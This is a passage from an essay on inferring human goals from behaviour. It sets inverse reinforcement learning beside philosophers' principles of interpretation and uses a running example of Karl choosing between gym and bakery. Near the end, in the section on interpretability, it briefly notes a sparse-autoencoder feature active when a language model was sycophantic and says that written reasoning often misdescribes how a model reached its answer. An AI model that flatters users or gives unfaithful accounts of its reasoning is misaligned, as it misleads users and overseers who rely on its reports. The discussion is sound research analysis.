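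This result covers Karl if he wants pastry. If he is weak-willed or wrong about the hours, he takes the worse action nine evenings in ten, and the result doesn't apply. If we also need the inferred reward to rank all the other policies correctly, the only error we can make in the Boltzmann model is a wrong value of β.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even the smallest errors of this kind can do a great deal of damage, though they had expected small ones to do little.

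For example, suppose Karl's friends meet at the bakery, and Karl has a discount factor of 0.90 and cares only about pastry, which is worth 2.20 to him. An observer who thinks his discount factor is 0.91 looks for a pastry reward p and a company reward f such that p + 0.91f = 2.20. One solution is p = −270.80 and f = 300. With Karl's real discount factor, these rewards make the bakery worth −270.80 + 0.90 × 300 = −0.80, so an assistant that used them would send him to the gym.

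The example depends on Karl having an extreme dislike of pastry and an extreme love of company. If we assume that neither reward is larger than 10, the same error changes the value of the bakery by at most 0.10. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but the observer has to be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Another of Skalse and Abate's results holds even when the size of rewards is limited. Suppose one Karl slightly prefers the bakery to the gym and goes there on 51 evenings in 100, while another slightly prefers the gym and goes to the bakery on 49. A tiny error could make us mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores how strongly a person wants something, so it treats the two as complete opposites. They prove that every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward has this problem. This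 seems minor when the preference is so slight, because the person loses little either way. It would be serious if the nearly even split came from strong wants that conflict.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward functions, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank everything in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true. This largely explains why the two groups reach such different conclusions. In the Lunar Lander game, the reward could not combine strong likes and dislikes in strange ways. A roughly correct model of Karl is probably enough for an assistant that knows he wants to be fit and only has to infer how often he would like to exercise, but it may not be enough for one that doesn't know what he wants.

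### Seeing the situation differently

So far, the observer and the person have agreed about what the options are. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, ask what happens when the two disagree. Someone who doesn't notice they are standing in a bike lane may seem to want a bicycle to hit them. That person may see the whole area as pavement, without having any false belief about bike lanes.

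Their main example is a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She treats every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who notices the unlocked door concludes that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues tested this in small mazes by comparing two programs. The first inferred only the person's rewards, while the second inferred them together with the person's simplified picture of the maze. In the hard case, a simulated person reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because reaching it in the other two required a shortcut the person hadn't registered. The first program confidently inferred the wrong preference, and the second inferred the right one. The researchers also showed the same paths to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the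 second program's.

The successful program already represented shortcuts and only had to account for whether the person noticed them. Accounting for a concept that the observer lacks is harder. Suppose the bakery is three miles away and Karl counts the walk there as his exercise. An observer who has divided his evenings into "pastry" and "fitness" can keep improving her model of his willpower without ever discovering this, because no reward function defined on those two categories can express it.

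### People who all fall short

Most of this work is several years old and used small simulated worlds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that needs no description of how people make mistakes. The observer supplies only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The program keeps every reward function under which each person stays within their limit, so adding a person can only narrow the set.

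In one test, 20 simulated people crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. The error was how far the truly best route fell short under the inferred reward. It dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with all 20. A standard Boltzmann-type method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigns high rewards to whatever people do often, and most people ignored most portals.

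Kim and colleagues then tried their method on a small language model, using five simulated demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The resulting reward scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the standard method. So a program can learn what good performance looks like from demonstrators who never achieve it, as long as they share a goal and fail in different ways.

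The limits are assumptions about error. Suppose we measure Karl's shortfall by the share of evenings he spends in the wrong place. It is 10 per cent if he wants pastry and 90 per cent if he wants to be fit. A limit of 20 per cent allows only the pastry goal, while a limit of 90 per cent allows both. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance. That works for arithmetic, where we can recognise a right answer, but to check Karl's performance we would already need to know what he wants.

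### The inner rational agent

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Traditionally, they assume that people are better off with what they choose. This assumption gives no clear answer if someone takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Behavioural welfare economists try to correct for mistakes by working out what the person would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, and they treat this as the person's true preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein have defended "nudges", such as putting the fruit first, on roughly these grounds.

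In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they become choices. They argue that psychology gives no evidence of such an agent, and that better reasoning would not necessarily produce consistent preferences. Someone with perfect information and self-control might still want cake more when it is in front of them, without having made any mistake. In that case, there may be no fact about whether they truly prefer cake or fruit.

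The objection applies equally to IRL, because in p(R) = π the planner also distorts a consistent reward function. When Evans and colleagues say that an agent prefers the cafe, they mean that the cafe has the higher value before any discounting for delay. For a weak-willed Karl, this means favoring his morning preferences over his evening ones, though nothing he does shows that the morning preferences are the right ones.

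The economists' best reply is probably that they can correct mistakes without assuming an inner agent. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Nobody thinks they wanted to be hit. We can show that they made a mistake by showing that they misunderstood their options, without a theory of their deepest preferences. Bernheim and Rangel would set such choices aside and keep the others, even if those are inconsistent. One option then counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available.

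This reply works well for a Karl who is wrong about the opening hours. We can ignore the evenings when he thought the gym was shut and look at what he does once he knows the right hours. It works much less well for a weak-willed Karl, who fully understands both options each time but would commit himself to the gym in the morning and choose the bakery in the evening. Both choices count, so we can't rank either the gym or the bakery as better for him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could accept that result, but an assistant trying to help him would still have to decide whether to reserve the pastry.

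## Principles of interpretation and learning assumptions compared

Karl's behaviour alone doesn't show whether an assistant should help him keep his promise to go to the gym or help him buy a pastry. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) settle such questions by making assumptions about planners and rewards. Philosophers' principles of interpretation serve much the same purpose. We can rewrite most of them as parts of a statistical inference, which lets us check which ambiguities each principle removes.

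### From principles to probabilities

Let h be what the interpreter knows about Karl's life, and let the planner p include his beliefs, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(p, R | behaviour, h) ∝ P(behaviour | p, R) × P(p, R | h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood, or how probable Karl's behaviour is if he has that planner and those goals. The second is the prior, or how probable the pair was before she watched him.

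| Principle | Statistical counterpart | Applied to Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Likelihood of the behaviour, given goals, beliefs and planner | If he wants pastry, he will probably go to the bakery |
| Charity about beliefs | Prior over beliefs, centred on the interpreter's own | He probably knows when the gym shuts |
| Charity about values | Prior over rewards, centred on the interpreter's own | He probably wants what she would want |
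| Humanity | Prior over planners and rewards, given the person's history | With an old timetable on his fridge, he may well have the hours wrong |
| Ban on gerrymandered (contrived) contents | Prior over the concepts that describe goals and beliefs | He may want fitness, but not fitness-unless-born-on-a-Monday |

Lewis's condition of fit requires Karl's behaviour to make sense in light of his goals whatever evidence he receives, which assumes that Karl is roughly rational. In statistical terms, the condition combines a likelihood with a prior over planners, concentrated on those that choose sensibly most of the time. Lewis takes this prior from common sense; it is the P(p) that Armstrong and Mindermann said behaviour can't supply.

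Davidson tells the interpreter to centre her prior on her own values but doesn't say how wide to make it. If she makes it narrow, because she thinks other people's values are nearly always close to hers, she will need a lot of evidence before she accepts that Karl prefers pastry to health.

The ban on contrived contents works like a simplicity prior in a language that has single words for pastry and fitness. A goal that depends on the day of one's birth takes longer to state in that language, so it has a lower prior probability. Lewis's appeal to natural groupings is then a reason for choosing that language over others.

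### Five ambiguities

If each possible behaviour is as likely under one interpretation as under another, no observation of behaviour can change the odds between them, so a principle of interpretation can favour one only by giving it a higher prior probability.

| Ambiguity | What removes it | What leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of rewards | Only a convention, or an assumption about how reliably people choose | All the principles |
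| Potential shaping | The ban on contrived contents, in part | Likelihood, rough rationality, charity |
| Belief traded against desire | Charity about beliefs or humanity, in extreme cases | Likelihood, rough rationality |
| Indifferent planner | Humanity | Likelihood, Lewis's fit, charity about values |
| Reversed planner | Rough rationality, humanity | Likelihood, the ban on contrived contents |

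Karl's odds of 9 to 1 tell us only the product of β and the difference in reward, so we can't infer the scale of his rewards from them. This doesn't matter while an assistant serves only Karl, but it does when the assistant has to weigh his wishes against his sister's. *Affect, desire and interpretation* (2023) explains that adding up people's preferences makes sense only if we can compare their strength. Assuming that everyone chooses equally reliably, and so has the same β, would give us a common unit, but we couldn't test that assumption using either person's choices.

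Potential shaping adds rewards and losses whose total is the same whatever Karl does. It doesn't change his choices in any situation, so no amount of observation can rule it out. But these extra rewards and losses are a contrived thing to want, so the ban on contrived contents counts against attributing them to him. Charity doesn't help much, because the interpreter's own choices leave her rewards underdetermined in the same way.

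Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. A woman holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to win Bob's affection by letting him take a large pot, and have judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. Calling is a sensible way to pursue either goal, even though the two are exact opposites.

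Charity about beliefs favours the estimate of Bob's hand that the interpreter would make herself. The principle of humanity favours the estimate that someone with the woman's experience of cards and of Bob would make. If the woman is a professional player, we can be fairly confident that she went by the odds and wants the money. Neither principle helps much when the two estimates are about equally reasonable. Nor does either rule out that Karl is mildly optimistic about his rent, which his preferences could conceal.

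The indifferent planner, which produces Karl's policy whatever he wants, is harder to exclude than it looks. Lewis's condition of fit allows it if every outcome is worth 0 to Karl, since whatever he does is then at least as good as the alternatives. Elliott discusses a similar case from Williams, the option-fatalist, who is always certain that what she does is the only thing she can do. Her behaviour is therefore the best option she sees, however badly it serves her goals. Elliott replies that nobody with an ordinary life and reasonable starting beliefs would come to think this. This reply relies on the principle of humanity and on how people learn from evidence. Charity about values would not be enough, because an interpreter could attribute her own admirable goals to Karl along with a planner that ignores them.

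Rough rationality excludes the reversed planner, since a person who always does what he hates most is not even roughly rational. Charity about values usually excludes it too, but can instead favor it. Suppose the interpreter loves company and Karl avoids it. If she uses a prior over values but none over planners, she will prefer the interpretation that Karl also loves company but is very bad at finding it.

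### Karl with stated priors

All three of our interpretations of Karl predict that he will spend about nine evenings in ten at the bakery, so an interpreter who observes him on ordinary evenings has no reason to change her prior. Suppose someone then shows him the gym's true opening hours. We assume that he now goes to the gym on a given evening with probability 0.2 if he wants pastry (he has lost his excuse), 0.3 if he is weak-willed (the sign prompts him to go) and 0.9 if he had the hours wrong.

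The table shows four interpreters' percentages for pastry, weak will and false belief, in that order. We treat the evenings as independent and round the results.

| Interpreter | Before the sign | After one evening at the gym | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable, thinks pastry worth wanting | 80 / 10 / 10 | 57 / 11 / 32 | 26 / 7 / 66 |
| Charitable, values health highly | 20 / 40 / 40 | 8 / 23 / 69 | 2 / 10 / 88 |
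| Humane, knows about the old timetable | 25 / 25 / 50 | 9 / 13 / 78 | 2 / 5 / 93 |
| Humane, knows about the bakery childhood and the sister | 80 / 15 / 5 | 64 / 18 / 18 | 37 / 16 / 47 |

After one evening at the gym, two of the interpreters still think Karl most likely wants pastry, while the other two think he had the hours wrong. After a second evening, all four favour the explanation that he had the hours wrong. Priors matter less as evidence accumulates, if the interpretations make different predictions.

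The agreement depends on probabilities that are assumptions about planners. If a weak-willed Karl would also go to the gym with probability 0.9 in response to the sign, we couldn't use the sign to distinguish weak will from false belief. An interpreter who initially considered the reversed Karl a thousandth as probable as the ordinary one would still do so after fifty years.

### An estimate or a definition

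A prior can be wrong, because it estimates something that doesn't depend on it. If a doctor thinks that 80 per cent of patients with a certain rash have measles but only 30 per cent do, her prior is wrong. Davidson's principles can't be wrong in this way, because on his view they define what it is to have beliefs and goals.

A statistician would give the reversed Karl a tiny probability, whereas Davidson would say that no such person could exist, since a creature whose every action defeated its supposed desires would not have those desires. This difference can affect what a machine does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system which maximises expected reward may concentrate on a very unlikely reward function if the possible gain is large enough. It can't do this with an interpretation that is impossible by definition.

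The two views are closer while evidence is incomplete, because Davidson could read "57 per cent pastry" as the chance that the full evidence would support the pastry interpretation. They disagree when all the evidence is in and two interpretations still do equally well. The prior still gives odds between them, but for Davidson there is no further fact about which one is correct for those odds to describe.

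Lewis is harder to classify. Elliott stresses that Lewis was a realist who took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour. The principles define those states by their typical role in people generally, and Karl's desires depend on which of the states he is in. So Karl might want fame even if the best interpretation of him alone would not include that desire. Statisticians do something similar when they fit a model to a whole population and use it to interpret one unusual member. This helps with unusual individuals, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since reversing everyone's planner and rewards at once would leave the predicted behaviour of the whole population unchanged.

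### Words as another unknown

IRL begins with a list of states and actions that somebody has already labelled, but Lewis's interpreter has no such list. On Elliott's reading, she has to work out Karl's experiences, the options he thinks he has, his beliefs and his desires together, because each constrains the others. She also has to work out what his words mean.

We could interpret Karl's "going to the gym" as a family joke that means going to the bakery. His morning announcements would then be true nine times in ten. On the principle that we should interpret his statements so that they are true, this interpretation is better than the one on which he is weak-willed. We reject the bakery interpretation because of how Karl uses the word "gym" elsewhere, for example when he cancels his gym membership or complains about the gym's showers. A record of where he spends his evenings contains none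 of that evidence.

The statistical version can accommodate language by treating meaning as another unknown with its own prior. Jara-Ettinger's 2019 review, *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, describes similar models from psychology, which treat a speaker as a rational agent who weighs the effort of speaking against its benefits. If someone says "the big cat" instead of the shorter "the cat", a listener can infer that the speaker knows of two cats. But these models assume that the listener already knows the ordinary meanings of the words. An interpreter who starts with no meanings at all, as in Quine and Davidson, has much more to infer, and the result depends more on the prior.

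### When the principles disagree

The principles don't always favour the same interpretation, so they have to be weighed against each other. Hattiangadi (2020), in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, argues that the interpreter can't solve this problem. Elliott retells the argument with three voters who rank the possible interpretations of Karl. Ms Charity ranks them by how reasonable Karl's attitudes are given his evidence, Ms Rationalisation by how well those attitudes justify his behaviour, and Ms Naturalness by how natural their contents are.

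Such an election could go wrong. Suppose Ms Charity also cares about health, and the voters rank our three interpretations as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Charity | False belief | Weak will | Pastry |
| Ms Rationalisation | Pastry | False belief | Weak will |
| Ms Naturalness | Weak will | Pastry | False belief |

Two of the three rank false belief above weak will, two rank weak will above pastry, and two rank pastry above false belief. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, with no winner.

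Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the general problem. Kenneth Arrow set four conditions for a rule that combines several rankings into one. The rule should cope with any rankings the voters might have, respect their unanimous preferences, let no single voter always prevail, and compare two options only by how the voters rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that no rule satisfies all four, except in the simplest cases. Hattiangadi argues that Arrow's theorem, or a variant of it, applies to interpretation, and concludes that even an interpreter who knew every non-semantic truth could not work out what Karl means and wants.

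In a 2014 lecture, *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation*, Hattiangadi also argued that each principle gives the wrong result on its own. Karl is neither perfectly rational nor all-knowing, so some false interpretation of him is more charitable than the true one. This objection does not apply if charity is treated as a prior, because priors are useful even though the hypothesis they rank as most probable is often false.

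Bayes' theorem also seems to solve Arrow's problem about voting, because it multiplies numbers instead of combining rankings. Samir Okasha defended this solution for scientists, who face the same problem when they choose between simple theories and accurate ones. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replies that it only moves the problem, because someone must still combine simplicity, scope and fruitfulness into a single prior probability, and Arrow's conditions apply to that step as well. We also have no common scale for judging whether one theory's extra simplicity outweighs another's extra fruitfulness. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* similarly concludes that avoiding Arrow's theorem would require implausibly fine distinctions between such virtues. Hattiangadi had suggested tentatively that charity and naturalness are incomparable in the same way.

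How serious this is depends on the principle. An interpreter can turn humanity into a probability without an exchange rate between virtues, because it rests on a factual question. We could in principle count how many people with an old timetable on the fridge have the hours wrong. But charity about values depends on how worthwhile a goal is, and no fact settles how many evenings at the bakery should outweigh the greater worth of being fit. An interpreter who turns charity into a prior sets that exchange rate herself when she chooses the prior's width.

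Elliott replies that Hattiangadi chose the wrong voters, because neither Ms Charity nor Ms Rationalisation considers what Karl would do if he learned something new, as the principle of fit requires. Elliott would put fit first and use the principle of humanity mainly to break ties.

In Arrow's terms, this makes fit a dictator. That seems acceptable, since principles of interpretation, unlike voters, have no right to a fair share of influence. But fit can't have absolute priority if we measure it by likelihood. Suppose Karl goes to the gym on the seventh of ten evenings. The pastry interpretation gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. The greedy pair, which rewards Karl for doing exactly what he does, gives it a probability of 1, so a strict fit-first rule would choose the greedy pair. Lewis avoids this result because he asks only for near-enough rationality,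 so a noisy interpretation can fit well enough for the principle of humanity to affect the choice. We then need to decide how much fit is enough, which again requires weighing one principle against another.

An engineer might accept all this without much concern. Hattiangadi argues against the claim that physical facts and principles of interpretation together determine what Karl wants. A system that helps Karl can still use a prior that someone chose on reasonable grounds, as long as its designers don't treat that prior as a discovered fact about what he wants.

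### How people infer goals

People seem to make roughly this kind of inference. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, or she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and started another. They propose that an observer imagines how a roughly rational person would pursue each possible goal, then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the woman's likely goal from what she did.

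To test this, they showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several possible goals. In their model, the figure incurs a penalty of 1 for each straight step or for standing still, and √2 for each diagonal step, so a rational figure takes the shortest route. The modeled figure usually but not always chooses the best move. In three experiments, people judged what the figure's goal was while it was moving, what its goal had been at an earlier point, and where it would go next.

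The experiments also compared different priors over goals. One allowed the figure to change its goal on the way, and another allowed it to have subgoals. Suppose the figure takes four steps towards goal A and then four towards goal B, and a step towards either goal is four times as likely if the figure wants that goal as if it wants the other. An observer who assumes a fixed goal gives each goal a probability of one half, because the evidence cancels out. An observer who thinks the figure has a one in ten chance of switching between A and B before each step is about 95 per cent sure that it now wants B. Because the priors lead to different answers, researchers can tell from people's judgements which one they are using.

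Baker and colleagues conclude that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in these simple displays, and are flexible about what kinds of goal they consider. Their model assumed that the figure could see the whole maze and had no false beliefs, so it left out one of Karl's main difficulties.

Children make similar assumptions early. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which babies between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal, even after the surroundings changed. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by age five, children infer what people believe and want by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit. According to Jara-Ettinger, a neural network needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby who learned the same way would have to see nearly 175,000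 labelled examples a day. The network was the state of the art in 2019, but the comparison suggests that babies begin with strong assumptions or acquire them much more efficiently.

Some of these assumptions look like the philosophers' principles. Jara-Ettinger imagines Sally taking a sip from a coffee cup and spitting it out. We infer that she didn't know there was leftover wine in it, without considering whether she knows she is standing up. People seem to do this by assuming that others share most of their beliefs and looking only for the differences that matter, which is close to the principle of charity about beliefs. Jara-Ettinger also argues that an observer needs to know what sorts of reward people generally care about, which ones matter in a given setting, and what this particular person is like. Together these amount to a prior much like the principle of humanity.

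Human inference also goes beyond the formula by handling preferences that depend on context or on combinations. Someone may enjoy coffee only after a meal, or like coffee with sugar but neither one alone. A reward function can represent such patterns one situation at a time, but we can't use it to predict what the person will want in a new situation. A prior over concepts can help if it includes "coffee with sugar" as something a person might want in its own right.

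Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that observers who agree about someone's goals probably share assumptions. Those assumptions may still be wrong. The figures in Baker and colleagues' mazes were shapes on a screen with no goals, and people can see such shapes as having minds even when told not to.

Our everyday success in predicting people is better evidence. When we arrange to meet friends, they usually turn up, so our assumptions about other people can't lead to wildly wrong predictions. But the reversed Karl would turn up just as often as the ordinary one. Successful prediction supports the assumptions that affect what we expect people to do, but it doesn't test the ones we use to choose between interpretations that predict the same behaviour.

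## Evidence beyond the policy

When two interpretations of Karl predict the same behaviour, only evidence other than behaviour could decide between them. Davidson and Lewis disagree about whether an interpreter may use such evidence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes Davidson's interpreter as working from behaviour alone and Lewis's as working from every physical fact about the person. He adds that the purely behavioural approach has gradually fallen out of favour.

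Lewis's interpreter knows the charge of every particle in Karl's body, and how each state of his brain depends on the others. In the method Lewis preferred in 1974, she uses these physical facts to work out Karl's behaviour and his evidence, then applies Rationalization and Charity to both. But none of Lewis's six principles connects the state of a particular group of neurons to a particular desire. Facts about the brain can help only if we add a principle that connects them to goals.

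### Inside the head

A device could have one part with goal X and another with goal Y, but with the wire from the second part disconnected. The second part would still rank plans by how well they would achieve Y, but its rankings would never affect what the device does or says. The device's complete policy would therefore give no evidence of Y, though an engineer with a wiring diagram would find it quickly. People may be slightly like this, since we keep some desires out of both our words and our actions.

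It is debatable whether the disconnected part has a desire at all. Chalmers thinks that desiring something plausibly consists partly in acting in ways one believes will bring it about. But the device would start pursuing Y if someone reconnected the wire. Christiano's lookup table doesn't include this fact, because it lists what a person would do after any observations, not after any repairs.

A machine could store Karl's whole policy as a list and look up what to do next. It would go to the bakery nine evenings in ten without ever weighing pastry against fitness. On Dennett's test it would have whatever goals Karl has, but someone who thinks goals are inner causes of behaviour would say it has none. The machine is a physical version of the indifferent planner, which produces Karl's policy whatever reward function it receives.

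Unlike behaviour, internal evidence could therefore give us good reason to think that Karl isn't an indifferent planner. We would have such evidence if neuroscientists could alter one state in his brain and he then pursued a different goal with the same skill. The reversed planner would be harder to exclude. Suppose one part of Karl's brain gives each option a number, and another part picks the option with the highest number. The number could measure how much he wants the option, or it could measure how much he hates it, in which case he always picks what he hates most. The wiring is the same on both accounts, so we still have to assume that people tend to go for what they want.

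Behaviour may reveal more about an agent's beliefs than it seems to. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a method for recovering an agent's model of its environment from its policy, without examining its internals. To recover the whole model, an observer must know the agent's best policy for several goals, much as an observer in IRL must see behaviour in several environments. For example, suppose a friend offers Karl a hundred pounds to fetch a bag from the gym at eight. If Karl would normally do far more for that sum but refuses, he probably thinks the gym will be shut. This inference requires knowing that he wants the money. The method may also underestimate what an agent knows.

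### Logging a machine's thoughts

Chalmers's propositional interpretability programme applies Lewis's problem to AI systems. The task is to work out a system's beliefs and goals from its algorithm, internal activity, history and the relevant facts about its surroundings. This is more practical than interpreting Karl, the person in Lewis's problem, because engineers can know nearly everything about a program's algorithm and can run the program under different conditions.

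The ideal result would be a thought log, a running list of a system's most important beliefs and goals. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A similar log for Karl at half past seven would show whether he thought the gym had shut.

Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to identify its goals. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A system that represents a war may expect one or want one. Chalmers reviewed the main methods available in early 2025 and found them much better suited to identifying concepts and beliefs than goals.

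One method is to train a second program, called a probe, to read a fact from a network's activity. Researchers did this with a network trained to play the board game Othello and could tell which squares held black tiles. When they changed the activity to correspond to a white tile, the network's moves changed accordingly. But they could train the probe only because they knew where the tiles were. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need independent information about the network's goals, which is what they would be using the probe to find.

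Another method, the sparse auto-encoder, re-expresses a network's activity using a very large number of units, with only a few active at once. In a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest auto-encoder had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed to have an interpretable meaning. Amplifying one of them made the model talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. Another was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model had the goal of flattering anyone, since someone can be a flatterer without aiming to be.

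Chalmers also considers the written reasoning that many models now produce before they answer. Its advantage is that it is already in sentences, which sometimes state goals. But it often misdescribes the process that led to the answer, and it leaves a lot out.

Even with better tools for looking inside a system, an interpreter would need a theory of what makes an inner state a belief or desire about one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they respond to them. The other is that a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. For desires, the second idea usually becomes the rule that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This rule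 is very close to Lewis's Rationalization Principle, so an interpreter who looks inside a system to avoid assuming rationality will probably end up assuming some of it.

What a state represents may also depend on things outside the system. The thermostat's "belief", for example, would be about water if we connected it to a tank. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Chalmers replies that we can include the surroundings among the facts we interpret, or settle for descriptions that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Such a description seems good enough for Karl, since an assistant can find out where the gym is.

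A more serious difficulty is that there may be no separate state that represents the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study in which mice's brains tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. Probe results can also depend on timing. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's activity contained longer plans and a broader picture of the grid before the model wrote out its reasoning, and sharper information about the next move afterwards. Someone who examined only the later activity could easily conclude that the model planned less far ahead than it did.

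### Others of Karl's kind

In *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) added a postscript to his essay on Karl, saying he had stated the problem too individualistically. If Karl is human, we should also look at other humans.

Lewis's example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When its hardware is in a certain state, S, it has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what S does in calculators of this model. Suppose one 58C leaves the factory with a defect that changes what S does. If we studied only this calculator, we would have no reason to connect S with that number. But Lewis says we would rightly interpret S as we do in every other 58C, so the defective one has the number in register 17 when it is in S.

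The correct scheme of interpretation is therefore the one that works best for the person's kind as a whole. In the loose wire case, a brain state that makes most people exercise is a desire for fitness in Karl too, even if it never makes him exercise.

The answer depends on which kind Karl belongs to. Suppose the state leads to exercise in people generally, but only to talk about exercise in people brought up as Karl was. Then Karl wants to be fit if his kind is humanity, but if it is the smaller group, he may only want others to think he wants to be fit. Lewis accepted that there may be no fact about which kind is right, and that Karl's desires would then be indeterminate wherever the two interpretations conflict. He suggested attributing to Karl only what all the competing interpretations agree on or, more daringly, everything included in any of them. He also allowed that human brains might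 differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl, as he is and as he might have been, in which case evidence about other people would not help us interpret him.

Interpretation by kind is also limited as a way to find mistakes. Lewis says that a state can fail to play its usual role only in exceptional cases. Comparing a person with others can therefore reveal a rare defect, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because that mistake is part of the normal pattern. If most people who want to be fit give in to pastry by evening, comparing Karl with them will show that he is normal without showing whether giving in is a mistake.

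### What Karl says

Karl also talks, but his own account of what he wants does not settle the matter. Lewis held that people's beliefs normally show in their speech, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires but did not see how to state it.

Karl's morning announcement does little to distinguish the three interpretations, because we would expect it under all three. Asking him when the gym shuts is more useful. Suppose the three interpretations are equally likely beforehand. We assume he would say "seven" with probability 0.95 if he has the hours wrong and 0.05 if he is weak-willed. If he wants pastry and announces a gym trip for show, he knows the right hours but might say "seven" as an excuse. The table gives the probability of each interpretation after he says "seven", for two assumptions about how likely he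 is to use that excuse.

| Interpretation | Excuse used 20% of the time | Excuse used 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pastry | 17% | 49% |
| Weak will | 4% | 3% |
| False belief | 79% | 49% |

In both columns, Karl's answer nearly rules out weak will. Whether it also distinguishes a false belief from a show depends on how honest we think he is. The 20 and 95 per cent figures are a small model of error in what he says, which we need for the same reason we need one for his walks to the bakery. If we try to learn this model by asking Karl whether he is honest, we need another model for that answer.

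Sincere people can be wrong about themselves too. The gym members who overestimated how often they would go were presumably not lying. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They conclude that we can't simply adopt people's assessments of how rational they are, because a slightly different history would have produced different assessments.

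What people say is still evidence of their goals. We have far more practice at judging when people are lying or fooling themselves than at inferring motives from a record of where they spent their evenings. People can also describe preferences that their everyday choices don't test. Karl has always lived by the sea and has never had to choose, but if he says he would be miserable in a town without it, an assistant can at least take that into account.

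### Goals that Karl has never shown

Most outcomes a person cares about never come up. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls predicting a person's attitudes toward these outcomes the value generalization problem. The problem grows as systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has reacted to before.

His solution starts from the fact that people make such predictions all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. A scorpion threatens the cousin's health, which the cousin almost certainly values. de Font-Reaulx argues that values generally have this structure. We want most things because we think they will help us get other things, so an observer can infer unknown values from known ones. He expresses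 this as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, r(o) is its value for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o makes more or less likely. Impact(o, x) is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't, using the person's own probabilities.

His main example is Miriam, who doesn't want the flu. Suppose that having it is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks a vaccination would reduce her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccination is worth (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.4) = 3 to her. An observer who knows her attitude to flu and her beliefs about vaccines can predict that she will want the vaccination, even if she has never had one.

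The inference works much less well in the other direction. If all we know is that being vaccinated is worth 3 to Miriam, she may want to avoid the flu, or she may think the vaccine useless but want to satisfy her employer. The same ambiguity arose between Karl's pastry and the company at the bakery, where only the total was fixed. de Font-Reaulx objects that IRL would treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. That is true of a crude version of IRL. Methods that separate immediate rewards from later ones can represent Miriam's reason, but they can't identify it with certainty.

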